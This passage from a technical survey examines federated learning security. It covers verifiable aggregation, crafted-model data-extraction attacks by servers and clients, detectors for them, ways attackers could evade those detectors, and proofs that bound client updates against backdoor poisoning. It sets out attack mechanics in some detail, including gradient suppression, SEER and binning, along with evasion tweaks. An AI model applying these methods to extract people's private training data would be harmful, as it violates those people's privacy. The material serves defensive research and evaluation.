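The simplest solution is the variant of federated learning in which clients receive the sum and compute the new model themselves. They can then ignore any other version from the server. With the standard rule, this reveals nothing new to a client that takes part in both rounds, since it could already compute the sum from the two models. FedAvg is even simpler if clients submit their full parameters, because the verified average is then the next model and they do not need the previous one.

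In Zhou's scheme, clients receive the sum in masked form, remove the mask and divide by the number of participants. Neither server sees the resulting model. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2026) also argue for hiding the sum from the server, because a malicious server may be able to reconstruct clients' data from it. But every client learns the model, so a server that colludes with one client can get it too.

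Alternatively, the server can prove that it carried out the whole step correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) does this for a rule that also filters out suspicious updates. For each parameter, a client publishes a Pedersen commitment, x·G + o·H, where x is the value, o is a random number, and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. The random o prevents the guessing attack on VeriFL. Anyone can add up the commitments to get a commitment to the total. If the server also revealed the total of the o values, this would be enough to check an ordinary sum.

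Filtering takes more work. The server compares the direction of each client's vector with the average direction, using the cosine of the angle between them, and leaves out vectors whose cosine is too low. Its zero-knowledge proofs establish three statements:

- The server calculated the products needed for the cosines correctly from the committed vectors.
- For each client, a hidden bit is 1 if the cosine reaches a public threshold and 0 otherwise.
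- The new model is the average of the vectors whose bit is 1, restored to their original lengths, apart from rounding.

The proofs do not reveal the vectors, the number of clients the server rejected, or their identities. The server then opens the commitments to the new model, so clients can confirm that the model they receive is the one in the proof.

The server could still cheat by leaving out submissions. Clients therefore post their signed commitments on a public bulletin board from which nobody can delete anything. After a deadline, whoever verifies the proof checks that it covers every valid submission for that round. Besides the usual cryptographic assumptions, the guarantee depends on the board, a clear deadline, and signatures that allow each client only one submission per round.

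In Lesaignoux and colleagues' tests, producing and checking the proofs took minutes and involved hundreds of megabytes of data. Both the time and the data grow in proportion to the number of clients times the number of parameters. On the curve they used, a commitment takes about 29 bytes, so a client with a million parameters would have to publish about 29 megabytes, and 1,000 such clients about 29 gigabytes. A few hospitals could handle the load, but phones could not. Phones could instead rely on an independent auditor to check the proofs and sign the hash of each new model. Phones that join late would then not need the proofs for all the earlier rounds.

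The larger limitation is that the server sees every client's update in the clear, because Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately leave out secure aggregation. Their proofs hide the updates only from the public and the other clients. Their system shows that a server can prove how it computed a model, but not yet that it can do so with the same overhead when it cannot see the updates.

*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) proposes a check that avoids cryptographic proofs but gives less certainty. In each round, one client secretly trains its update to produce an odd response, such as labelling a dog as a bird when the picture contains a small red square. If the next model gives the same response, the server probably included that client's update. Later training soon erases the response. The server does not know which client is checking, so it cannot include only that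 client's update. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, the method was over 1,000 times faster than cryptographic alternatives.

Over 100 rounds, the test had a 99.99% probability of detecting a server that omitted updates. If the rounds are independent, that is only about 9% per round, which gives little protection against an attack that needs one round. The test also shows only that a particular update went into the model. The server still computes the next model, so it could add crafted parameters that leave the odd response intact.

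### The choices that remain

Even if every round is computed correctly, training can start from a bad model. In most of these protocols the server supplies the initial parameters, and it can craft malicious ones that look ordinary. For instance, the trap weights of Boenisch and colleagues can closely resemble the random numbers with which training normally begins. In Zhou's protocol, each of the two servers sends the clients a random seed, and the clients generate the initial model from both seeds. Neither server controls the result as long as the two do not collude. If training starts from a pretrained model, clients download it from a public source instead, so the servers cannot alter it, but the clients still have to trust whoever published it.

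The server may also choose the cohort. If every client in a round is a Sybil, the server can produce any sum it wants and prove it correct, and honest clients will accept the resulting model in the next round. Flamingo limits this by using public randomness to select each cohort from a fixed list of clients. A malicious server can still leave out a limited share of the cohort by treating those clients as dropouts.

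A single malicious client can do almost as much damage if nothing limits the size of its update. Suppose the server wants everyone to receive the crafted parameters θ*. Under FedSGD, its ally submits

n · (θ − θ*) / η

With S for the sum of the honest clients' updates, the training rule then gives

θ(new) = θ* − η · S / n

The resulting model differs from the crafted model by no more than an ordinary training step. In the one-parameter example, suppose client 2 is malicious, θ is 1, η is 0.1 and the server's target θ* is 5. The honest gradients of clients 1 and 3 add up to 6. Client 2 submits −120, so the new parameter is 1 − 0.1 · (6 − 120) / 3 = 4.8. The sum is correct and every client receives the same model. Client 2 did not need to know the honest updates, so forcing it to commit to its own update in advance would not have prevented the attack.

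The filter used by Lesaignoux and colleagues makes this harder if at most half the clients are malicious, because it rejects vectors whose direction differs too much from the average. Their overhead tests used a cosine threshold of 0.903, which allows an angle of about 25 degrees. An attacker could stay within that range and still move the model over several rounds.

Malicious clients can also attack without the server's help. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a client sends manipulated updates to an honest server and uses gradient inversion to reconstruct images from the other clients' data. The authors consider this more realistic than a compromised server, since companies usually run servers in controlled environments and attackers can more easily join as clients. Filtering out suspicious updates and adding noise did not reliably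 stop the attack, and in some cases these defences improved the reconstructed images by 10–15%. Model-dependent masks and proofs of aggregation would not stop it either, because every client holds the same model and the server has computed it correctly.

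## Can a client recognise a model built to extract its data?

A client can compare hashes and check proofs to find out where a model came from, but not whether it is safe to train on. A crafted model can pass both checks if the server chose the starting parameters or a malicious client submitted a huge update. The client's software can also examine the model itself, as it would any file from an untrusted source, and refuse to train on it if a check fails.

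### Fixed rules

The simplest rule is to accept only an approved architecture. The client's software defines the network, and the server supplies only the parameter values. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, point out that common machine-learning libraries already work much like this. When PyTorch or TensorFlow loads parameters for a layer that the client's model lacks, it either reports an error or ignores them. Inserted layers therefore fail even if the client never checks for an attack. The rule does not help if the server's operator also writes the client software and can change the network's definition.

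Newer attacks do not change the architecture. *ARES* (2026) changes only weights and biases, because participants usually agree on the architecture in advance and would reject a different one. *No More Guessing* also assumes that clients do not check the parameters they receive.

The approved architecture must be safe too, because the cascade attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi works even on an honestly trained network, whose parameters would pass any inspection. The malicious version of the attack mainly adjusts the first layer's biases, and one variant recovered 98% of a batch of 300 without any data resembling the client's.

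Other rules apply to the parameters and the finished update.

| Rule | Attacks it stops | Attacks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved architecture only | LOKI, inserted binning layers | Any attack that changes only parameters |
| No filters that merely copy the image | Trap weights placed behind convolutional layers | Attacks on networks without such layers, or on the last layers |
| No zeroed layers or extreme values | Basic gradient suppression, MineGrad, the basic last-layer attack of Wen and colleagues | Versions with small non-zero values |
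| No all-zero updates | Gradient suppression, if enough other clients refuse | The canary-gradient attack, silencing with a well-trained model |

The rule on copying filters comes from *Hiding in Plain Sight*, by Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues. For each filter in the first convolutional layer, the client divides the largest absolute value by the sum of all the others. This ratio is infinite for a filter that only copies, because all its other entries are zero. It stayed below 0.3 in the 12 networks they measured, including eight honest ones.

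A client that looks for zero gradients has to check each layer separately, because the bias of the last layer usually still gets a gradient in a silenced network. A ban on zero parameters is easy to evade. In the canary-gradient attack, the server silences one channel by setting γ and β to 0, so that γ·x̂ + β is never positive. If the layer normalises 4,096 values together, no x̂ can exceed 64, so the server could instead choose γ = 0.001 and β = −0.1, which keeps the result below −0.03 for every possible image.

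### Does one example dominate the gradient?

Fixed rules describe known tricks. Garov and colleagues wanted a test for a whole class of attacks, those that isolate one example by suppressing the gradients of the others. They call their measure the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, or D-SNR. The client computes the gradient of each example separately and measures its length in every fully connected and convolutional layer. For each layer it then calculates

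largest length / sum of all the other lengths

and D-SNR is the highest value for any layer. If four examples have gradients of length 3, 3, 2 and 2, the ratio is 3/7, or about 0.43. If an attack shrinks three of the four to 0.01 and leaves one at 3, the ratio is 100.

D-SNR is infinite for the original attack by Wen and colleagues. Garov and colleagues gradually weakened the attack to see whether it could escape detection, but the reconstruction succeeded only while D-SNR was unusually high. Some honestly trained models also had a high D-SNR, for example after overfitting. Garov and colleagues consider this a useful warning, because such a model exposes one example whatever the server intended.

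They then built SEER, an attack that D-SNR does not detect. SEER trains the model together with a secret decoder, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that only the server knows. This cancels almost everything except one image's contribution. No example stands out in the gradients the client can see. On 100 batches of 128 small photographs, SEER recovered a good copy of one image from 90% of the batches, and D-SNR and the filter test detected none of the successful attacks. The strongest version of Wen and colleagues' attack succeeded on 77% of batches, but succeeded undetected on only 4%. When the gradients of four or eight clients were summed, SEER still recovered an image in 41% to 53% of attempts.

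D-SNR also misses much cruder attacks. Wang and Li inserted Fowl and colleagues' binning layer into ResNet-18. All 128 neurons had the same weights and their biases were in almost perfect order, yet D-SNR stayed close to 0 because binning exposes many examples at once and none dominates.

D-SNR can also miss model inconsistency attacks on secure aggregation. It compares examples within one client's batch, while these attacks isolate one client's update within the sum across clients. In gradient suppression, for example, the target trains an ordinary model on its own data, so its D-SNR score is ordinary too.

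### Watching the first steps of training

Wang and Li argue that no attack can be both effective and hard to detect in realistic federated learning. They consider SEER impractical for two reasons. First, it uses batch normalisation, which rescales each image's values using the average over the batch. This lets the server look for the brightest image in a batch, and there is nearly always exactly one. Many modern networks normalise each image separately, and with those networks the server must fix a brightness cut-off in advance. Second, several local training steps overwrite the settings the server chose.

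The argument does not fully support the conclusion. Without batch normalisation, the chance that exactly one image passes the cut-off falls to about 37%, which is still a serious risk for a client. The point about local steps also does not apply to every attack, since LOKI, Scale-MIA and the canary-gradient attack all worked under FedAvg.

Wang and Li also propose a detector that runs before normal training begins. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples. After each step, it records the average, spread and largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually target, and of the outputs of up to three batch-normalisation layers. It then computes a Z-score for each number:

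Z = (current value − average of earlier values) / standard deviation of earlier values

A very high score raises the alarm. The check took less than a second on a powerful graphics card.

The evidence for this detector is thin. Wang and Li report scores for only one attack, that of Wen and colleagues, in which the altered biases scored up to about 100 billion. In an honest training run, the highest scores stayed below 4,000, but one of the scores for the attacked weights was also in this range, at about 2,160. Honest scores can be this high because the standard deviation is calculated from at most a few nearly identical values, so even a small change can produce a huge score. Wang and Li give no detection or false alarm rates, and no scores for SEER, the attack for which a new detector is most needed.

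### Comparing the new model with the old one

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) reports much fuller tests. Its detector has one part for attacks with handcrafted parameters and another for attacks that find parameters by training, such as SEER.

Handcrafted attacks tend to make neurons in a layer copies or multiples of each other, whereas honest training makes them differ. For each fully connected layer, the client therefore computes four quantities and raises the alarm if any one looks wrong:

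- *Neuron diversity* is the average distance between the weight vectors of two neurons. It is 0 if all neurons are identical, and the standard threshold is 0.001.
- *Rank ratio* is the number of linearly independent weight vectors divided by the largest number possible. A value below 0.8 is suspicious.
- *Weight entropy* measures how varied the weights are after the client sorts them into a fixed set of ranges. It is low if a few values keep recurring, and the threshold is 3 bits.
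- *Bias order* is suspicious if the biases rise steadily from the first neuron to the last or are evenly spaced, as they can be in a binning attack.

Trained attacks leave no such patterns, but they change how the model behaves. In one example, a client's accuracy on its own data collapsed when the server sent a SEER model in round 150. Each client therefore keeps the model it trained in its last round and runs both models on its data. It raises the alarm if at least two of these are true:

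- The highest loss on any example is above 10 and more than 10 times the old maximum.
- More than 10% of examples have a loss over three standard deviations above the old average.
- The 95th percentile of the losses has more than tripled.
- The standard deviation divided by the mean, a measure of relative spread, has grown by more than half.

SEER also makes gradients unusually small, so the client compares their lengths as well. It raises one alarm if the average length falls by more than 50%, another if the average falls by more than 90%, and another if the standard deviation falls by more than 20%. Again, two alarms are enough, so a fall of more than 90% in the average is sufficient by itself.

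Carletti and colleagues simulated training with 10 and 100 clients, whose data had different mixes of classes. They tested SEER, Scale-MIA, Geminio and a paired-weight attack, in which each neuron's weights are a negative multiple of its partner's. The detector caught every attack in all 22 combinations. The false alarm rates, averaged over ten runs, were as follows.

| Attack tested | Images | False alarms, 10 clients | False alarms, 100 clients |
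|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-MIA | CIFAR-10 | 33.9% | 0.1% |
| Scale-MIA | Fashion-MNIST | 24.3% | 0.1% |
| Scale-MIA | TinyImageNet | 0% | 0% |
| Paired weights | Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% |
| Paired weights | MNIST | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| SEER | CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| SEER | CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0.1% |
| SEER | TinyImageNet | 0% | 0.1% |
| Geminio | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 0% | 0% |

False alarms occur in honest rounds, so their rate depends on the network and training settings, which differed between attacks. More cautious thresholds reduced the two highest rates to about 4% and still caught nearly every attack. In another test, where all clients had similar data, the false-alarm rate for Geminio on TinyImageNet was 22.8% with 10 clients. An organisation would therefore have to tune the thresholds to its own training, using rounds it knows to be honest.

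Most of the false alarms in the two worst cases came from the loss comparison. The old model has just been trained on the client's own data, while the new one averages many clients' updates, so a client with unusual data will often find that the new model does worse. If such clients keep withdrawing, the shared model will learn even less about data like theirs. Honest models also change quickly early in training, so a large change at that stage is weaker evidence of an attack.

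The checks also take time. For 64 images on a data-centre graphics card, the loss comparison took 1.4 to 14 seconds and the gradient comparison took 11 to 19 seconds. Both would take much longer on a phone.

### Clients with no earlier model

The comparison needs a trusted earlier model, which a phone that takes part only once does not have. Carletti and colleagues suggest that it use a freshly initialised network or a public pretrained one instead. A pretrained model is a sensible baseline for fine-tuning, since an honest model will stay fairly close to it, but a random network is a poor baseline. Well-trained models tend to produce small gradients, so if a phone joins in round 900, an honest model's gradients may look suppressed next to the random network's, which is the sign of SEER. The loss comparison can instead miss an attack, because a random network is so bad at the task that a crafted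 model can also be bad without raising an alarm.

Carletti and colleagues included first-time clients in a test in which 30% of clients took part in each round. They report an area under the curve between 0.989 and 0.999, which is the probability that the detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random honest round. But each client took part about 30 times over 100 rounds, so only about one check in 30 involved a first-time client. In a large phone network, nearly all checks would involve first-time clients.

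### Attackers who know the test

Carletti and colleagues ran each attack with its original code and settings, so the perfect detection rates apply to attackers who do not know about the detector, whose design is now public.

The tests for handcrafted parameters look easy to evade. The order of neurons in a layer does not affect the output, so a server using binning can shuffle them to leave the biases unsorted. It can also double one neuron's weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. The output stays the same, but the neurons are no longer identical, and the server can correct for the factor when it reads the gradient. Adding a little random noise then makes the weight vectors linearly independent and the weights more varied. The noise shifts the bin edges and blurs the recovered examples somewhat, but it need not ruin them.

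Evading the comparison of losses and gradients is harder. The server would have to train the crafted model for three goals at once:

extraction loss + λ · ordinary training loss + μ · penalty for suspicious statistics

Here λ and μ set the weight of each goal. The server can estimate the statistics from data similar to the clients', but it cannot know exactly how the model will behave on each client's data. The extra goals may also make extraction less effective. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that future attackers will need models that behave consistently with earlier ones, but they do not test how much data such attackers could still extract.

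The canary-gradient attack of Pasquini and colleagues suggests that a server can avoid detection if it extracts only a little information. The attack gives the server a yes-or-no answer about one client, which is far less than a batch of photographs but can still be damaging. Attacks that extract less may therefore be harder to detect, and there may be no point at which clients are completely safe.

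A server can also avoid exposure by following the protocol. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) studies such a server, noting that malicious servers risk exposure if clients inspect their models.

### One false alarm in a hundred

Suppose 10,000 clients take part in a round, and the detector never misses an attack but raises a false alarm for 1% of clients that receive an honest model. The probability that an alarm is correct then depends on how many clients the server attacks.

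| Clients with a crafted model | True alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | about 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

If the server targets one client, that client's alarm goes unnoticed among 100 false ones. If it sends the crafted model to every client, the number of alarms reveals the attack, but only to someone who can collect and count them. Clients normally communicate through the server, which can suppress their reports, so they would need another channel, such as an independent auditor who receives signed alarms.

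False alarms also add up over time. At this rate, a hospital that takes part in 200 honest rounds has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, if the rounds are independent. Staff who see several may start to ignore them.

### What should a client do after an alarm?

In Carletti and colleagues' procedure, the client stops training and notifies the server. Notifying the server helps if the model was damaged by accident, but a malicious server only learns that the client noticed. Wang and Li advise the client to skip the round, which is reasonable even when the alarm is doubtful, because a false alarm loses only one update.

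Withdrawal protects other clients only if fewer than t remain, which aborts the run. With 1,000 clients and t = 667, at least 334 of the 999 clients silenced by gradient suppression must withdraw to protect the target. If only 300 run the check and withdraw, 700 clients remain and the server still receives the target's update.

A high false alarm rate can make honest rounds fail. If 33.9% of 1,000 clients withdrew from an honest round, as in the worst of Carletti and colleagues' tests, 661 would remain and the round would fail.

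When every client receives the same crafted model, those who withdraw protect themselves but leave the others more exposed. Suppose 100 clients hold 64 images each and the server has 6,400 bins. Each image then has about a 37% chance of a bin to itself. If 30 clients leave, the chance rises to about 50% for the images that remain. (This gives the server no new power, since it could already have excluded those clients by treating them as dropouts.)

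A client that becomes suspicious of the model after sending its masked input may still be able to protect its data. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the server then needs at least t clients to release their shares, so the sum stays hidden if enough clients withhold theirs. In one-shot protocols, clients must finish checking before they send their only message.

A client can reveal private data by withdrawing, because secure aggregation does not hide who drops out. Suppose a client's 64 images had an average loss of 0.5 under its old model, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a maximum of 1.5. The server sends a model that behaves the same except on one photograph, where the loss is 20. If the client has that photograph, its highest loss rises more than thirteenfold and the relative spread of its losses rises from 0.8 to about 3. That meets two of the conditions, so the client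 withdraws, and the server learns that it probably has the photograph. Tests that use only the model's parameters avoid this problem because their results do not depend on the client's data.

A client could hide that it suspects the model by staying in the round and submitting zeros, but this would help a gradient suppression attack, which relies on getting zeros from everyone except the target. Submitting random values would also hide the suspicion, and would protect the target by spoiling the sum. However, with 1,000 clients and a 1% false alarm rate per client, fewer than one in 20,000 rounds with an honest server would produce a usable sum.

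## What do proofs about client inputs establish, and whom do they protect?

Because secure aggregation hides each client's update, a malicious client can submit a vector a thousand times too large and ruin the sum without the server being able to tell who did it. Cryptographers developed *input validation* to prevent this. Each client proves that its hidden input obeys a stated rule, such as a limit on its norm. If a proof fails, the protocol either excludes that input or stops the round. These proofs protect the model and its users from malicious clients, but they do much less to protect a client's data from the server.

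### Bounds on an update

Most rules limit the size of an update. A *range* rule requires every entry to lie between two values. The *L∞ norm* is the largest absolute value of any entry. The *L2 norm* is the update's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The update (3, −4, 0) has an L∞ norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 5.

An L∞ bound only loosely limits the L2 norm of a vector with many entries. If each of a million entries can be as large as 0.01, the norm can reach 10. An L2 bound limits the update's overall influence but lets the client concentrate it on a few entries.

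Such a bound would have blocked the attack on the one-parameter model in which a malicious client submitted −120 and moved θ from 1 to 4.8, close to the attacker's target of 5. With a bound of 10, the honest gradients of −2 and 8 still pass, but the malicious client can submit nothing below −10. θ then moves only to 1 − 0.1 · (6 − 10) / 3, or about 1.13. A bound therefore gives clients some indirect protection by stopping another client from planting crafted parameters in a single round.

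### Commit, prove, verify, aggregate

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, add proofs to secure aggregation with pairwise masks. Their protocol has four main steps.

1. *Commit.* For each entry x, the client sends a Pedersen commitment, gˣ·hʳ, where g and h are public and its mask r serves as the random number. The client also sends gʳ.
2. *Prove.* The client proves that every x is in the permitted range and that both values contain the same r.
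3. *Verify.* The server checks the proof. If it fails, the server discards the input and flags the client as corrupt.
4. *Aggregate.* The server multiplies the remaining commitments, which adds up their exponents.

For inputs of 5, 2 and 9, the product is g¹⁶·hᴿ, where R is the total of the masks. The server learns R in the usual unmasking step, divides by hᴿ and searches for the exponent of g, which is 16. The search is quick because the sums are small.

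A client could prove that its input is small and still ruin the sum by using a mask other than the one it agreed on with its peers. The server therefore multiplies the gʳ values and compares the result with gᴿ. If they differ, the server abandons the round and restarts with other clients.

A common way to prove that x lies between 0 and 15 is to commit to four binary digits, prove that each digit b satisfies b·(b − 1) = 0, and show that the digits make up x. This works for 9, which is 1001 in binary, but not for 120, which needs seven digits. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, which combines the range proofs for all entries into one short proof.

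L2 bounds need extra care because the arithmetic wraps around. For example, if a client submits (10, 1) and the arithmetic is modulo 101, the squares add up to 101, which counts as 0, so the update appears to have length 0. RoFL prevents this by also limiting the size of each entry so that the sum of squares cannot wrap around.

In *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the client proves an L2 bound B differently. It finds four whole numbers whose squares add up to B² minus the squared length of its update. For the update (3, −4, 0) and a bound of 6, the difference is 36 − 25 = 11 = 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. Every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, so a client whose update is within the bound can always find suitable numbers. If the update is too long, the difference is negative and no such numbers exist. The client must again show that nothing wraps around, but an efficient, approximate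 proof is enough for that.

### Who does the checking

The Prio system (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) uses two or more servers run by different organisations. Each client splits its input into random-looking shares, one per server. The servers can add shares without help, but checking a rule such as b·(b − 1) = 0 also requires multiplication. So the client computes the products in advance, packs them into a polynomial and sends each server a share of it. The servers then test the polynomial at a random point, which almost certainly reveals any false product.

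*EIFFeL* (2021) uses this kind of proof with a single server. The other clients act as Prio's servers, so each client secret-shares its entire update with all the others. The system can enforce any rule and remove malformed updates, but each client's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) again uses proofs that a single server checks. RoFL needs a commitment for every entry, whereas ACORN uses one 256-bit commitment for the whole vector. One version, ACORN-detect, aborts if the clients' masks do not cancel. The other, ACORN-robust, identifies the clients responsible. Neighbouring clients must make identical commitments to the mask they share, so a mismatch exposes a cheat as long as one of the two is honest. Clients must commit before they know who their neighbours will be, which stops malicious clients from arranging to be neighbours.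 The server then removes the cheats over several further rounds.

Armadillo avoids those extra rounds by replacing pairwise masks with two layers of encryption, much as Willow does. Each client encrypts its update under a short key and splits the key among a committee of other clients. The client proves that it did both correctly and that its update is within the bound. If a committee member receives a false share, it reveals the share to the server and proves that the client sent it. The server can therefore remove the client without deciding whom to believe.

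*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses two servers and moves some of their work to the clients. A client splits each entry of its update into binary shares of fixed length, which limits the entry's size. With three bits, for example, no magnitude can exceed 7. To compute the sum of squares, the servers need shares of random numbers a and b and of their product. Generating these jointly is slow, so the client supplies them and the servers check them. The client also works out which messages the servers should exchange about its update and sends a digest of them, so that an honest server can notice if the other departs from the protocol.

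*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh et al., 2025) also prevents a malicious server from falsifying the result. For each shared value x, the two servers hold shares of α·x, where α is a secret number and each server knows only part of it. A server that changes its share of x would have to change α·x to match, which it cannot do without knowing α.

| Design | Servers | Who checks the input | Rounds involving clients | If a client's input fails |
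|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 2 or more | The servers, using shares | Submission only | The servers drop it |
| RoFL | 1 | The server | 6 | The server drops it, or restarts the round if the masks are wrong |
| EIFFeL | 1 | The other clients, using shares | 4 | The protocol removes it |
| ACORN-detect | 1 | The server | 7 | The protocol aborts |
| ACORN-robust | 1 | The server, with help from neighbours | 6, plus a number that grows with log n | The protocol removes it |
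| ELSA | 2 | The servers, using shares | Submission only | The servers drop it |
| Armadillo | 1 | The server, with help from a committee | 3 | The protocol removes it |
| AlphaFL | 2 | The servers, using authenticated shares | Submission only | The servers leave it out without learning that it failed |

### What the proofs cost

The single-server designs differ most in how much data each client must send.

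| Design | Entries in the update | Clients | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 262,144 | any | 0.7 MB |
| ACORN-detect | 262,144 | 1,000 | 1.03 MB |
| ACORN-robust | 262,144 | 1,000 | 1.35 MB |
| RoFL, L∞ bound | about 262,000 | 1,000 | over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | about 10,000 | 100 | 94 MB |

The ACORN figures assume that 5% of clients are corrupt and 5% drop out. If both rates rise to 33%, ACORN-robust needs 14 MB. Bell and colleagues extrapolate that EIFFeL would need 240 GB per client with 1,000 clients and 262,144 entries. EIFFeL is practical only for small groups and models. With 100 clients, it took 2.4 seconds per round to train a digit classifier.

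Computing time is a burden for all the single-server designs. A RoFL client took 154 seconds to prove an L∞ bound on 262,000 entries on a 16-core cloud machine, and 477 seconds on a two-core one. The server needed another 19 to 20 seconds to check each client's proof. An ACORN-detect client took under 80 seconds for 250,000 entries on a standard laptop. Armadillo's measured times ranged from about 3 seconds for 1,024 entries to 18 seconds for 16,384, with most of that time spent on the L∞ proof.

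Armadillo's main advantage is that the server waits for clients less often. Ma and colleagues estimate a total wait of 12 seconds with 1,000 clients, compared with 90 to 130 seconds for ACORN-robust. They simulated the network delays and estimated how much computation ACORN-robust needs from its operations, because no implementation of it existed.

Lycklama and colleagues reduce the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds by checking only a random sample of entries, which the server picks after the client has committed to all of them. They check about 3,700 entries, which leaves at most one chance in 100 million of missing an attack that pushes at least 0.5% of entries over the bound. If only one entry is over the bound, the same sample catches it 1.4% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack on so few entries would have to be extraordinarily sophisticated, but Bell and colleagues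 reject sampling in a similar protocol because changing one or a few entries by a large amount can corrupt a model. Sampling is also unsafe for L2 bounds, since a single unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

Two-server designs are much faster. In Rathee and colleagues' tests, ELSA ran 146 to 305 times as fast as RoFL and 6 to 8 times as fast as Prio. AlphaFL took 25% to 79% longer than ELSA. *PRoVeFL*, which supports more complicated filters than norm bounds, reports speeds up to 10 times ELSA's.

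The difficulty is finding an independent organisation to run the second server. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to arrange this, even with an outside non-profit. In *Heli*, Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues try to make the second server almost free to run. Adding up 32 yes-or-no values from each of ten million clients costs $1.13 in cloud computing for the main server and a tiny fraction of a cent for the second. Heli is designed for simple statistics, though, and the main server's costs rise with the number of values, so it would not suit large model updates.

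### How much poisoning the bounds prevent

Lycklama and colleagues tested norm bounds against *backdoors*, which make a model misclassify particular inputs but otherwise work normally. One model classified handwritten digits, with 30 of 3,383 clients in each round, and the other classified photographs, with 40 of 100.

Without an L2 bound on updates, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits and by 100 for the photographs. The models then classified sevens as ones and green cars as birds. Bounds of 4 for the digits and 5 for the photographs stopped this, even when the attacker knew the bound and used methods designed to work within it.

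An attacker who takes part in every round is harder to stop. Bounds still prevented backdoors for ordinary sevens and green cars, with little loss of accuracy, but not for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style or aeroplanes in one airline's colours. Honest clients seldom have such examples, so their updates do little to correct the model. Under a bound, a single persistent attacker reached 50% success after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 for the photographs. Attackers can also turn a common input into a rare one by adding an unusual pattern of pixels.

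Bounds also fail if the attacker controls enough clients. For ordinary sevens, the backdoor had almost no effect when up to 6.6% of each round's clients were malicious, but it worked more than half the time when 26.7% were.

In large phone networks, an attacker can easily control one phone but not a large share of every cohort. Lycklama and colleagues therefore consider norm bounds worthwhile despite these gaps. Bell and colleagues cite Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found the bounds sufficient in practice against attacks meant only to make the model worse.

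An attacker who wants to steal data can use the same slow approach. Under FedSGD, c malicious clients in a cohort of n can shift the model by at most c·η·B / n per round, where η is the learning rate and B is the bound. In the one-parameter example, a bound of 10 lets the malicious client move θ by at most 0.33 per round, so moving it from 1 to 5 takes at least 12 rounds. The experiments measure backdoors, so they do not show how long it would take to plant a model that extracts data.

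In RoFL, the server can save time by letting clients train on a new model while it is still checking the proofs from the previous round. If a malicious client has planted crafted parameters in that model, the new updates may contain other clients' data. The server therefore waits for the checks to finish before it unmasks the new sum, and discards the round if a proof fails. This protects clients from each other, but a malicious server could unmask the sum without waiting.

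### Zeros pass every test

In gradient suppression, the server is the attacker. It sends the target a normal model and sends everyone else one that makes their updates zero. In the one-parameter example, the inputs are then −2, 0 and 0. All three are within the bound of 10, so the clients can prove that their inputs are valid. The server checks the proofs and computes the sum, −2, which is the target's update. With 1,000 clients, it would receive 999 valid proofs about zero vectors and one about an ordinary update.

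Better proofs of the same kind would not help, because the statement they prove is already true. Fake clients can also submit zeros with valid proofs. Bell and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They prove ACORN secure on the assumption that the server does not send crafted models, and suggest that clients compare hashes of the models they received.

A minimum length for updates would rule out zero vectors, but the server checks the proofs and could accept zero vectors anyway. Even if someone else checked, the rule would miss the canary-gradient attack and silencing with a well-trained model. It could also exclude honest clients late in training, when gradients naturally shrink.

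Adding proofs can also weaken the original guarantee against a malicious server. The security proofs for pairwise masks need an idealised hash function because the simulator corrects its fake inputs by changing the function's output. But if each client has committed to that output and proved it correct, the simulator can no longer change it. Ma and colleagues conclude that RoFL and ACORN-detect lack a valid proof of their claimed privacy against a malicious server. This is not an attack on either protocol, and they do not rule out such a proof for other protocols. For Armadillo, they claim privacy only against a semi-honest server.

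Two-server designs have a different gap, because their checks on client inputs may fail if a server is malicious. Su, Bangalore and colleagues point out in *SCIF* that Prio, ELSA and similar systems mainly guarantee privacy in that case, not that the inputs are valid. In Heli's formal definition, the trusted party skips the validity check if either server is corrupt. Rathee and colleagues likewise promise neither a working norm check nor a correct sum if one of ELSA's servers is malicious.

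A wrong sum can threaten privacy because the sum determines the next model. One malicious server could shift ELSA's sum so that the next model has crafted parameters. The honest server would unknowingly send out the same parameters, so clients that compared the two servers' copies would find no difference. AlphaFL's authenticated shares should expose such a shift before anyone uses the sum.

### When the rule is a question

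Validation reveals something about each client separately, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. How much it reveals depends on the rule. If the server can choose any rule, it could require each update's entry for a certain word in a keyboard model to be zero. A client would fail if its user had recently typed that word, so the server would learn which users had typed it, even though it sees only the sum of the updates.

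Norm bounds are safer if clients scale down any update that exceeds the bound. An honest client then always passes the check, so the result reveals nothing about its data. If clients didn't scale their updates, the server could send a model that produces a very large gradient for one particular photograph and see which clients fail.

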